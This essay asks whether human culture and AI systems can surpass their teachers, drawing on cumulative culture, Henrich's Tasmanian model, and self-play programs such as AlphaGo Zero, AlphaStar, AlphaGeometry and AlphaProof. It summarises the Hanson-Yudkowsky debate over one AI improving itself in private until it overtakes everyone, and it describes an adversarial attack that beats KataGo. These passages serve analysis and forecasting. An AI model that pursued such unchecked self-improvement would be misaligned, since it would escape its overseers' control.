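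In one sense this supports the proof by contradiction that Yampolskiy reported, that a program which can rewrite itself until it solves a problem could solve it from the start. With unlimited time, the first version can compute anything its successors can, since it can produce and run them. But in practice time matters most. A program that needs 95 years to factor a number computes the same thing as one that needs a second, but it is no use to someone waiting for the answer.

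The halting theorem sets no practical ceiling, because it rules out only a method that correctly decides whether every program stops. A system could keep finding ways to decide more programs indefinitely. It could also settle whether a given program stops within a billion steps by running it for a billion steps. People have never had a general method either, so a system doesn't need one to surpass them. If an AI system proved Goldbach's conjecture, it would have done something no mathematician has managed, while still having no general method for deciding whether programs stop.

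## What the growth of human culture and technology shows

People have settled many mathematical questions without being taught how by a more intelligent species. Their distant ancestors could not read, write or prove anything. Natural selection produced human brains, but it can't have produced most of what people now know, because those brains have probably changed little in the last 50,000 years.

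Chollet thinks human intelligence resides mostly in civilisation, so he would say that civilisation supplied the rest. That doesn't explain where the first culture came from, which is Dixon's question, or settle whether AI systems could build their own.

### How knowledge builds up

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared it to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forward but cannot slip back. According to *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), this buildup depends on people discovering improvements and on others copying them well enough for the next discoverer to start from there.

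*The cultural evolution of technology* describes what the Central Inuit needed to survive an Arctic winter at about 25 degrees below zero. To make clothes, they had to cure caribou hides, make needles and thread, and cut and stitch the pieces. They built snow houses and, because they had no wood, heated them to about 10 degrees above freezing with soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. A clever stranger with the same snow, seals and caribou would probably freeze to death before working out how to make all this.

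Small differences in copying accuracy greatly affect how long a skill survives. Suppose a woman teaches one grandchild to make a fish trap, the grandchild later teaches one of her own, and so on. If each lesson succeeds 90% of the time, an average of ten people in the line will know the skill before somebody fails to learn it. At 95% the average is 20, and at 99% it is 100. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses a similar result from Lewis and Laland to suggest that culture may have become useful quite abruptly, once our ancestors copied one another accurately enough.

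The archaeological record shows no sign of a complete culture arriving at once. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, and carefully shaped hand axes first appear about 1.7 million years ago. Barbed bone points from Africa are about 89,000 years old (Henrich 2004, *Demography and Cultural Evolution*). The record is patchy because wood and leather rot, so some steps may have been larger than they look. But what survives fits a gradual build-up, which is a reasonable answer to Dixon.

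### Children, apes and a chain of players

In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests measured reasoning about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others measured social skills, such as copying a solution that someone had just demonstrated.

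| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tests but about twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved a special ability to learn from one another, which gives them access to everything else. But a human gave all the tests, which may have made the social ones harder for the apes.

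Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist who wrote the 2004 paper, also thinks natural selection favoured the best cultural learners once there were fire, cutting tools and clothing to learn about, as Collins reports in *Henrich’s The Secret of Our Success*. Collins also mentions that chimpanzees learn the best strategy faster than people in matching pennies, a game in which each player tries to outguess the other. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe a rival explanation, that the evolution of greater individual intelligence allowed people to build more complex cultures. The children's lead on the social tests fits Henrich's account better, but two-year-olds are a poor guide to the intelligence of adults.

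Other animals have traditions too, but researchers disagree about whether any have cumulative culture. Homing pigeons are one candidate, because their routes can become more efficient as experienced birds fly with new ones. Stout and Hecht say everyone agrees no other species comes close to the extent and complexity of human culture.

Tessler and colleagues observed knowledge accumulating in the laboratory. They arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight and asked each person to play ten unfamiliar video games, with only two lives per game. After each game, players could edit the advice they had received from the previous player and pass it on. Their bonus depended partly on how well the next player did.

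The first players in the chains completed almost 20 levels on average. That average rose by about 1.5 levels with each later position in the chain, and the typical message grew from two sentences to six. Bad players did little lasting harm, because the advice they had received usually still reached later players. A player could fail at the first level of a game, and the next player in the chain could still win the whole game.

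The researchers compared the chains with people who played alone and had as many lives as they liked. In most games, a chain and a lone player reached the same level after about the same number of lives. In those games, written advice let a series of people who each played briefly match, but not surpass, one person who played for a long time. Every player also began with knowledge from existing culture, such as how to read and that keys open doors.

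### How a society can lose skills

Henrich's 2004 paper is about how Tasmanians seem to have lost technology over time. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land between the two. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians were using about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more.

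Tasmanians had once made some of the things they lacked. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had disappeared by 3,800 years ago, although Henrich acknowledges that some of the earlier ones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

His model explains how this could happen without anyone becoming less clever. Suppose that everyone who learns to make nets tries to copy the best net-maker. Most of them fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment. If *α* is the usual shortfall and *β* measures how much the results vary, the average skill changes in each generation by

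Δ*z̄* = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*).

Here *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, ln is the natural logarithm, and *ε* is a constant, about 0.577. The shortfall lowers the average skill, while the other term raises it because the best of many learners is likely to be better than the best of a few. The two cancel when ln *N* = *α*/*β* − *ε*. If the shortfall is seven times the variation, the critical number of learners is e^(7 − 0.577), or about 616.

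At that ratio, only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the person she copied. With 616 learners, nobody does in most generations, but occasional large gains make up for the frequent small losses. A simple skill, with a shortfall three times the variation, needs only about 12 learners. The table gives the change in average skill per generation, in units of *β*.

| Learners | Simple skill (*α*/*β* = 3) | Complex skill (*α*/*β* = 7) |
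|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| 200 | +2.9 | −1.1 |
| 616 | +4.0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | +5.2 | +1.2 |
| 10,000 | +6.8 | +2.8 |

A group of 200 people could therefore get better at making clubs while forgetting how to make nets. Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania, where archaeologists have found evidence of small improvements in stone tools as well as lost skills. The people across the strait were no cleverer than the Tasmanians, but while the two groups were in contact, each was an outside source for the other.

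However, the critical number is very sensitive to the ratio. Changing the ratio from 7 to 6 lowers it to about 227, and changing it to 8 raises it to about 1,674. Most estimates put several thousand people in Tasmania before Europeans arrived, which would have been enough for a ratio of 7 if they all learned from the same few experts. The model can explain the losses only if the skills were harder than a ratio of 7 implies or if bands seldom met. It also assumes that the distribution of results has a long tail of unusually good ones. With a bell curve that has the same average shortfall and spread, the critical number would be about two million.

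The archaeologist Krist Vaesen and three colleagues disputed the whole approach in 2016. According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they found no data to support the claim that population size directly affects how fast a group innovates, and they argued that the Tasmanian record contradicts the model. The same researchers make the wider case in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016). They also ran simulations in which people learned only from their parents, or copied one another without regard to skill, and in those simulations the link between population size and complexity disappeared.

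Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper had already covered this. If people copy the best expert a proportion *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*. Copying experts a tenth of the time makes change ten times slower but leaves the critical number the same. The effect vanishes only when *p* is exactly zero. They argue that *p* is above zero in practice, since children usually learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is noticeably better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and respected shamans.

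They also object to tests that use census figures, because a small group may exchange ideas with many neighbours. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, since there are no records of how often people exchanged ideas 5,000 years ago. Experiments provide better support. In a 2013 experiment that they cite, by Maxime Derex and colleagues, players made virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in groups of two to 16, and the larger groups were better at preserving the more complicated design. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for another paper. The arithmetic is sound and the laboratory effect seems real, but the explanation of what happened in Tasmania is still in doubt.

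### Inventing alone and after a glimpse

Some inventions happened more than once among people who had no contact with each other. The ancestors of Native Americans left Asia before anyone farmed, but people in Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America domesticated plants, as others did in the Middle East, China and New Guinea. Writing began in Mesopotamia a little before 3000 BC, in China by about 1200 BC, and in Mesoamerica during the first millennium BC. (Scholars disagree about whether the Egyptians had the idea themselves or got it from Mesopotamia.)

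None of these inventors had a more capable example to learn from, but they may still have had help from outside. Farming began in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and more stable. People as intelligent as the first farmers had lived through tens of thousands of colder years without farming. The change in climate may have mattered more than any new idea.

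Far more societies learned to write from someone else. Usually they adapted an existing script, as the Romans did with the Greek alphabet, which reached them through the Etruscans. Sometimes they borrowed only the idea of writing. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber called this kind of borrowing "stimulus diffusion" in 1940, and one of his examples was Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who devised a script for his language although he could not read English.

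Sequoyah knew that white settlers could put speech on paper, and in about 1809 he began trying to create a way to write Cherokee. He first gave each word its own sign, but there were too many words. Then he noticed that the words were made from a limited number of syllables, and by 1821 he had about 86 signs, one for nearly every syllable. He borrowed some shapes from printed English but not their sounds, so the sign that looks like a D stands for the vowel "a". Within a few years, thousands of Cherokee could read.

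Sequoyah took about 12 years to invent a writing system, which people who could talk had failed to do for tens of thousands of years. Some of the difference comes from circumstances, since the first scribes in Mesopotamia had temples and grain stores to keep accounts for, and earlier people did not. But an inventor who knows that something is possible also knows that the search is worth continuing, and roughly what to look for. Sequoyah's glimpse of writing fits the idea of a trigger well, because it was a single input that contained almost none of the answer, and the people who supplied it could not have written Cherokee themselves.

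The independent inventions are evidence against needing such a glimpse, but they suggest that it saves time, perhaps an enormous amount. For AI, the difference between impossible and very slow may matter less than it sounds if a system would need ten thousand years of computing to find what a person could have told it in one sentence.

### A language without a complete model

Until the 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. Many communicated with their hearing families through home signs, gestures a family works out for itself. A school for special education in Managua began teaching deaf children in 1977, and a vocational school followed in 1980, bringing several hundred deaf children and teenagers together for the first time. The teachers tried to teach them Spanish and lip-reading, with little success.

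On the buses and in the playground, the pupils combined their home signs into a shared system. Younger children who arrived later learned it from the older ones and made it more regular, and linguists now recognise the result, Nicaraguan Sign Language, as a full language. In 2004 the psychologist Ann Senghas and colleagues compared how signers of different ages described a cartoon character rolling down a hill. The oldest signers tended to show the rolling and the downward movement in one gesture, as hearing Nicaraguans do when they talk. Younger signers more often made one sign for rolling and another for down. Separate signs are more useful because a signer can combine each of them with other signs.

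The younger children therefore ended up with a richer language than the one they had learned from. Nobody had taught them a complete sign language, but they had plenty of other input, including home signs, the gestures of hearing people, a finger alphabet that some teachers used, and later some contact with foreign signers. They also corrected each other constantly, because a signer can see from a friend's face when he hasn't understood.

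They also had human brains, which had evolved among people who talked. A group of 400 chimpanzees at the same school would not have produced a language. A single deaf child in a hearing family doesn't produce one either, although she may invent an impressive set of home signs. The case suggests that a community of learners can go beyond what it was shown when its members are already capable of language and have reason to understand one another.

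### Teachers for each person, none for the species

Almost everything an individual knows comes from somebody else. A woman who can do calculus today would almost certainly not have invented it, or even numerals, if she had grown up alone. This is the best evidence for the argument that intelligence needs an outside source, and Chollet relies on it.

The species as a whole had no teacher. Each person's outside source was other people, who had their own teachers, going back to animals that knew almost nothing. Culture grew from that start because each generation added a little to what it had received. This contradicts Descartes's view that such a chain must start with something at least as great as everything that came after it.

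Whether human history counts for or against the argument depends on whether the system is one person or all of humanity. One person gets nearly all of her ability from outside, mostly from people who know more than she does. Humanity had no superior example from outside to learn from, but it did get other inputs from its surroundings. The Inuit who first burned seal fat in a lamp, for example, had seals and soapstone to work with, and the winter killed people whose lamps didn't work. Because humanity received food, information and correction from its surroundings throughout, it is a poor example of a closed system.

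A language model trained on human writing is like the woman who learned calculus, which suggests that it would know very little without people. A large group of AI systems that runs experiments and teaches its successors is more like humanity. Humanity advanced without a more capable teacher, so it's hard to argue that such a group would need one, but this doesn't show how much the group could do by itself or how quickly.

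### Three readings of the human record

In blog posts from 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed on the related question of whether a small group, or one AI, could improve itself in private until it overtook everybody else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Hanson describes an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and plans to keep going until it can take over most industries. He thinks Douglas Engelbart came closest to doing this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public a mouse, video calls and hypertext. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson thinks this happened because a few big ideas are never enough, and tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large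 community of makers and users.

On this reading, human progress came from many people trading and copying, and a lone AI would have to rely on the same network. Hanson adds that ideas have become harder to keep secret. Early humans displaced their rivals, but farming and industry spread to many groups, so the pioneers gained a smaller advantage.

Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's loop was too weak. He focuses on how quickly a system's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Engelbart's programs made his team's work easier but didn't improve anyone's brain, so he had to rely on the same brains for the next idea. Yudkowsky gives this as one reason human brains took over and Engelbart didn't. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises the related argument that chimpanzee and human brains are biologically very similar, so there may be some "secret sauce" that makes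 progress fast once evolution, or an engineer, finds it.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, took over the case for gradual progress, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. He argues that evolution was not selecting for scientific ability. A chimpanzee that is slightly better at passing on knowledge has hardly any more offspring, since most of the benefit goes to others. A simple change could therefore have made chimpanzees far better at culture, but there was little selection pressure to produce it early. AI developers always look for useful abilities, so they should find such changes one by one, and progress should be smoother.

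Ngo finds this plausible but far from conclusive, because people overlook simple things too. He notes that most AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee. His very rough estimates were about a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and about a 30% chance that people would keep finding all the simple and powerful changes to AI.

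None of the three thinks that human progress required a more capable mind, but they disagree about what it did depend on. If Hanson is right, an AI would still need the rest of the economy long after it surpassed individual people. If Yudkowsky is right, it might need very little from outside once it could redesign its own thinking. Christiano's argument is mainly about speed and is compatible with either view.

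### Whether copies of an AI could form a culture

Culture makes up for the fact that people forget and die, but a program can keep its records indefinitely. In Tessler and colleagues' experiment, lone players matched whole chains of players because they had enough lives, which suggests that one system with enough time and memory might not need successors.

Henrich's formula gives a rough idea of what exact copying would change. If a learner gets the expert's skill by copying a file, the shortfall *α* is zero and the skill can't decay. Progress then depends on the variation *β* and the number of learners. The formula uses the logarithm of that number, so going from a thousand copies to a million would not quite double the rate of progress. If all the copies try the same thing, *β* is zero and the formula predicts no progress.

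Henrich (2023) argues in *What makes us smart* that larger, more diverse and better connected networks of minds innovate faster. Copies of one AI model are numerous and well connected, but they start with the same knowledge and blind spots. They can still become different, as identical twins do, if they work on different problems and keep what they learn. Someone would have to design them to do this, or they would have to discover its value themselves.

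More communication can also be harmful. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that where innovation requires substantial resources, individuals do better by imitating. Innovation then declines, and eventually there is less worth imitating. AI systems that immediately shared every promising result could all end up pursuing the first good idea.

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tested whether programs trained by reinforcement learning could accumulate skill over generations. In the simplest task, a program had to guess a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each right guess and losing one for each wrong one. In another, it had to visit coloured goals in an unknown order on a grid of 49 squares while seeing only nine squares at a time. A third was a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which the program looks for a short route through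 several cities without seeing where all of them are.

Each new program could watch the best member of the previous generation, but less and less often as training went on. It was rewarded only for doing the task well, not for imitation, so it could ignore its predecessor. On the digits, programs that had learned from one earlier generation outperformed a single program that had trained for as long as five generations. The researchers think the single program settled too early on what it learned first. In the route-finding task, the second generation also beat a program with five generations' worth of training, but later generations improved little.

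In a separate version, the programs' parameters stayed fixed and they accumulated knowledge only in short-term memory. To teach them to learn from others, the researchers first trained them alongside an expert program that could see the hidden answers, with some errors added on purpose. The programs relied too much on an expert that was too accurate and learned nothing useful from one that was too random. With the right amount of error, later generations did better on the digits than the expert they had trained with.

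That is a small but direct case of artificial learners surpassing the expert they learned from. But the programs had considerable outside help. People chose the tasks, wrote the rewards and provided the expert, and the training procedure picked the best program in each generation. Every task also had a definite answer or a measurable score, so the programs never had to decide what was worth learning.

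In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tried something similar with language models. Their agents played a game in which one player could give up some resources so that another received twice as much. The most successful half of each generation survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations and ended up with more resources, while groups of GPT-4o did not. Results for the same model sometimes differed quite a lot between runs.

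## What programs learned from their own play and from proof checkers

In one of Cook and colleagues' experiments, programs surpassed an expert, but only after training alongside it. Seven years earlier, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) had trained AlphaGo Zero without an expert, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The result is old by AI standards, but it is still the clearest evidence that a learner can reach narrow superhuman capability without a superior example to learn from.

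### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero's single neural network receives the current position, the seven before it and the colour to play. It produces a probability for each possible move and a number *v* between −1 and 1, where −1 means that the player to move is certain to lose. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

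Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each one follows a possible line of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, moves that have turned out well in other simulations and moves that few simulations have tried. When a simulation reaches a position that the search hasn't examined, the network evaluates it, and the program updates its estimates for the moves that led there. After all the simulations, the program chooses a move according to how many of them went through each, so its choice can differ from the move that the network gave the highest probability.

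Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search might find a strong reply to A that the network had missed, and send 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations through B. The search then gives B a probability of 75%, and training adjusts the network to rate B more highly before any search.

Training also uses the result of the game. If *z* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *π* stands for the search's probabilities and *p* for the network's, the procedure tries to reduce

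(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. If the network estimated 0.4 and the player lost, the first term is 1.96. An estimate of −0.9 would have made it 0.01. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. A score of this kind makes a language model's best successor an exact copy of it, but AlphaGo Zero's network copies something better than itself, which is its own judgement after 1,600 simulations.

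The program therefore makes better examples for itself by computing for longer. These examples stay tied to real Go because the rules determine who won. Even when both players move at random, one who is far ahead near the end will usually win, so the network can learn to evaluate those positions first. The search can then steer towards the winning ones from slightly earlier positions, and the knowledge gradually spreads back to the opening.

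### The comparison with human games

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

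Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner. It later discovered several of the corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred variations unknown to them. But it was slow to learn ladders, long forced capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. It played better than the self-taught program at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. On a set of professional games, the network trained on human games chose the professional's move 54% of the time, and the self-taught one 49%. Since the self-taught program had never seen a human game, its 49% suggests that much of what professionals know about Go comes from the game itself and is not just custom.

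This comparison is between pure imitation and self-play, so it doesn't show that human games are a bad place to start. AlphaGo Master started from human games, improved by self-play, and beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat Master 89–11. Master also used human-designed board features, so the human games may not explain its loss. The table gives each program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games.

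| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

The strongest program in the table becomes the weakest without its search. Even after 40 days of training the network to match the search, the search still adds more than 2,000 points. Sun and colleagues' equations predict that self-improvement will stall as a model's answers catch up with its ability to judge them. Progress stalls less easily in Go because improving the network also improves the search.

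DeepMind then removed some of the Go-specific parts of its method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which used one method for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and in a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, so the margin may overstate AlphaZero's advantage. The result is still impressive because AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. AlphaZero had also found the 12 most popular human openings by itself. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to show that a game-player could be both general and strong.

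### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero lacked only one of the five things a learner can get from outside, the superior example. For information, it had the rules, which let it work out the position after any sequence of moves. Its builders gave it the goal of winning. They also designed the network for a square grid and used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change who is winning, though AlphaZero did not use that fact.

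To correct the program's play, its designers had to choose a scoring system carefully. The rules people use for Go give no definite score if the game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so the program trained with the stricter Tromp-Taylor rules. AlphaZero also needed considerable computing power, using 5,000 specialised processors just to generate its games.

AlphaGo Zero received everything except its resources at the start, and Silver and colleagues report that it then trained without human intervention. This makes it a good real example of Schaul's closed system.

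DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), called the method "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That fairly describes how the program plays, but its builders took the network's design from image recognition and developed the method through earlier versions that learned from human games. They may therefore have needed human examples to build a program that doesn't need them.

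### Where self-play fell short

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, needed human games. At each step there are about 10^26 possible actions. A program that has learned to fight with ground troops, for example, will use aircraft badly at first and lose more often, so training will discourage it from building them. Aircraft become worth building only once it can carry out thousands of steps well, which it is very unlikely to do through random experiments.

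AlphaStar therefore began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of ranked players. It then improved by reinforcement learning for 44 days, with a penalty for straying too far from human play and, in some games, a reward for following a strategy from a human game. It finished above 99.8% of ranked players, but a hundred or more people still ranked above it, so it was not superhuman.

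The team ran smaller tests on one map to see how much the human games mattered. The program reached an Elo rating of 1,540 with every use of human data and 149 with none, below the 418 of the easiest opponent that comes with the game. Because the tests limited the amount of training, they don't rule out success through self-play in StarCraft, but they show that human examples saved a great deal of searching.

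Self-play can also cycle without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns only to beat her latest opponent will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. AlphaStar's designers avoided this by keeping old versions as opponents and adding programs trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. By the end, this "league" had nearly 900 players. According to Google DeepMind (2019), the league ran automatically, but every program in it started by learning from human games.

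Go seemed free of these problems until researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned mainly from self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack built around a closed loop of stones. KataGo doesn't detect that its own loop is in danger, and the attack worked even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help.

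KataGo's developers tried to repair the fault by training it on such positions. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an adapted version of the researchers' attacking program still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. A further adaptation won 56% against the May 2024 version, which had more of this training and ran 65,536 simulations per move. The paper describes the positions as easy for a person to handle correctly.

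The rules of Go scored every game KataGo played correctly, but KataGo got no feedback on games it never played, and a copy of it would not attack in this way because it had the same blind spot. In practice, KataGo's training did not meet Schaul's condition of broad enough experience. An outside opponent exposed the weakness, and it did not have to be stronger overall. It did not have to be human either, since another program found the weakness first, though people had to decide to look for it. AlphaStar's league included such opponents by design.

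### Inventing theorems

A proof checker can judge a proof as reliably as the rules of Go can judge a game, but mathematics has no opponent to supply new problems. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems like those at the International Mathematical Olympiad for secondary-school students, made up its own. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trinh, Wu and colleagues started with nearly a billion random geometrical figures. A deduction engine, software that applies fixed rules of geometry, derived everything it could about each figure. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, none of them from human collections of problems.

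The engine cannot add a new point or line to a figure, and many proofs need one. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, for example, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner. This makes two triangles with matching sides, so their angles match too. The researchers got examples of this trick from the random figures. If the engine's proof of a fact about a triangle used another point in the figure, they moved that point from the theorem's statement into the proof, so that a solver would have to think of adding it.

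AlphaGeometry uses a language model trained from scratch on these proofs. Its deduction engine first deduces what it can about a problem. If the engine gets stuck, the model suggests a new point and the engine tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems that people had translated into its language. The engine alone solved 14, and the engine with human-designed rules for adding points solved 18. The previous best program, which used an algebraic technique called Wu's method, had solved 10.

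Later work makes the language model look less important. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, found that older symbolic methods, which do not learn, came within four problems of AlphaGeometry. Combining AlphaGeometry with Wu's method solved 27. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random solved 25, the same number as AlphaGeometry, and that better hand-made rules solved 28. The random method also beat the human-designed rules in the original AlphaGeometry study, so the engine or the number of attempts must account for part of the difference. AlphaGeometry shows that a program can generate useful training problems for itself, but it is weak evidence that learning from them was necessary.

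The 2025 team also warned that programming mistakes in AlphaGeometry might have let faulty proofs through, so an olympiad gold medallist checked the proofs from the team's own system by hand.

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry2, like the first version, trains on theorems it generates. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report that it solves 84% of olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the first version. It had over ten times as much training data, and the core of its engine ran more than 300 times faster. People also extended the language in which it states problems, so that it could express 88% of them instead of 66%. Practice on its own theorems could not have helped with problems that its language could not state. The first version solved about 82% of the problems it could express. At that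 rate, the wider language alone would have raised the overall score to about 72%, more than half of the improvement.

### Learning from proofs that pass

AlphaProof handled algebra and number theory, working in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) outlines the method. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then used the AlphaZero algorithm to search for a proof or disproof of each problem, and learned from those that Lean accepted.

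AlphaProof tolerates bad translations better because it searches for disproofs as well as proofs. If the translator turns "every even number greater than 2" into "every even number", the new statement may be false, but it is still an exact statement that AlphaProof can try to refute. Such a mistake wastes some effort on a less interesting problem, but the program doesn't learn false mathematics from it.

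At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. People translated the problems into formal language by hand. During the contest, AlphaProof also made up variations of the problems and trained on them until it found a full solution.

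AlphaProof depended on human work far more than AlphaGo Zero did. Its language model had already learned from existing text, its practice problems came mostly from people, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that it would have been impossible without the contributors to the proof checker Lean and to Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics. But it did not need human proofs of the problems it practised on, because Lean checked its attempts.

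| | What people supplied | What the program generated | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules and scoring | All its games | The rules of Go |
| AlphaStar | The game and 971,000 human replays | Games against a league of programs | Who won, with rewards for human strategies |
| AlphaGeometry | Deduction rules and ways of building figures | 100 million theorems with proofs | The deduction engine |
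| AlphaProof | Text, about a million problems, Lean and Mathlib | Translations, proofs and variations on problems | Lean |

### People learning from the programs

Once a program has passed the best people, it can become their outside source. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a way to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. The sample is small, and doing better on the exercises may not win more games, but the result is direct evidence that people can learn at least some of what AlphaZero found by itself.

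Go offers evidence on a larger scale. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions. The researchers think the programs may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

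Because a program did the judging, players who had only memorised a program's usual openings would appear to have improved. The programs also have blind spots, such as KataGo's trouble with loops. But in ordinary positions they are far stronger than people, so much of the improvement is probably real.

Professional Go players' brains did not change when AlphaGo appeared. If better examples improved their play, something other than brainpower had been holding them back, probably the difficulty of finding good new moves when everyone around them had learned the same ones. Their case resembles Sequoyah's after he glimpsed writing.

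### Which other fields are like this

AlphaGo Zero could try any move and see its exact consequences using very little computation. Every game ended in a definite result, and winning was exactly what its builders wanted, so even a strange way of winning counted as success.

Self-play also kept the difficulty matched to the program's skill, whereas AlphaGeometry got hard problems only by chance. Only about 9% of the proofs it generated involved adding a point, and roughly 0.05% were longer than its average proof for the olympiad problems. It got around 50,000 of these long proofs only because it generated 100 million proofs in total. Most of AlphaProof's problems came from people.

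Other games share most of these advantages. In poker, for example, players can't see each other's cards, but the rules still settle who wins. Computer programming shares some of these advantages. A computer can run a program many times and measure how long it takes, so the search for faster programs is well suited to this approach. Correctness is harder to measure, because a sorting program that passes tests on ten lists may still crash when it gets an empty one.

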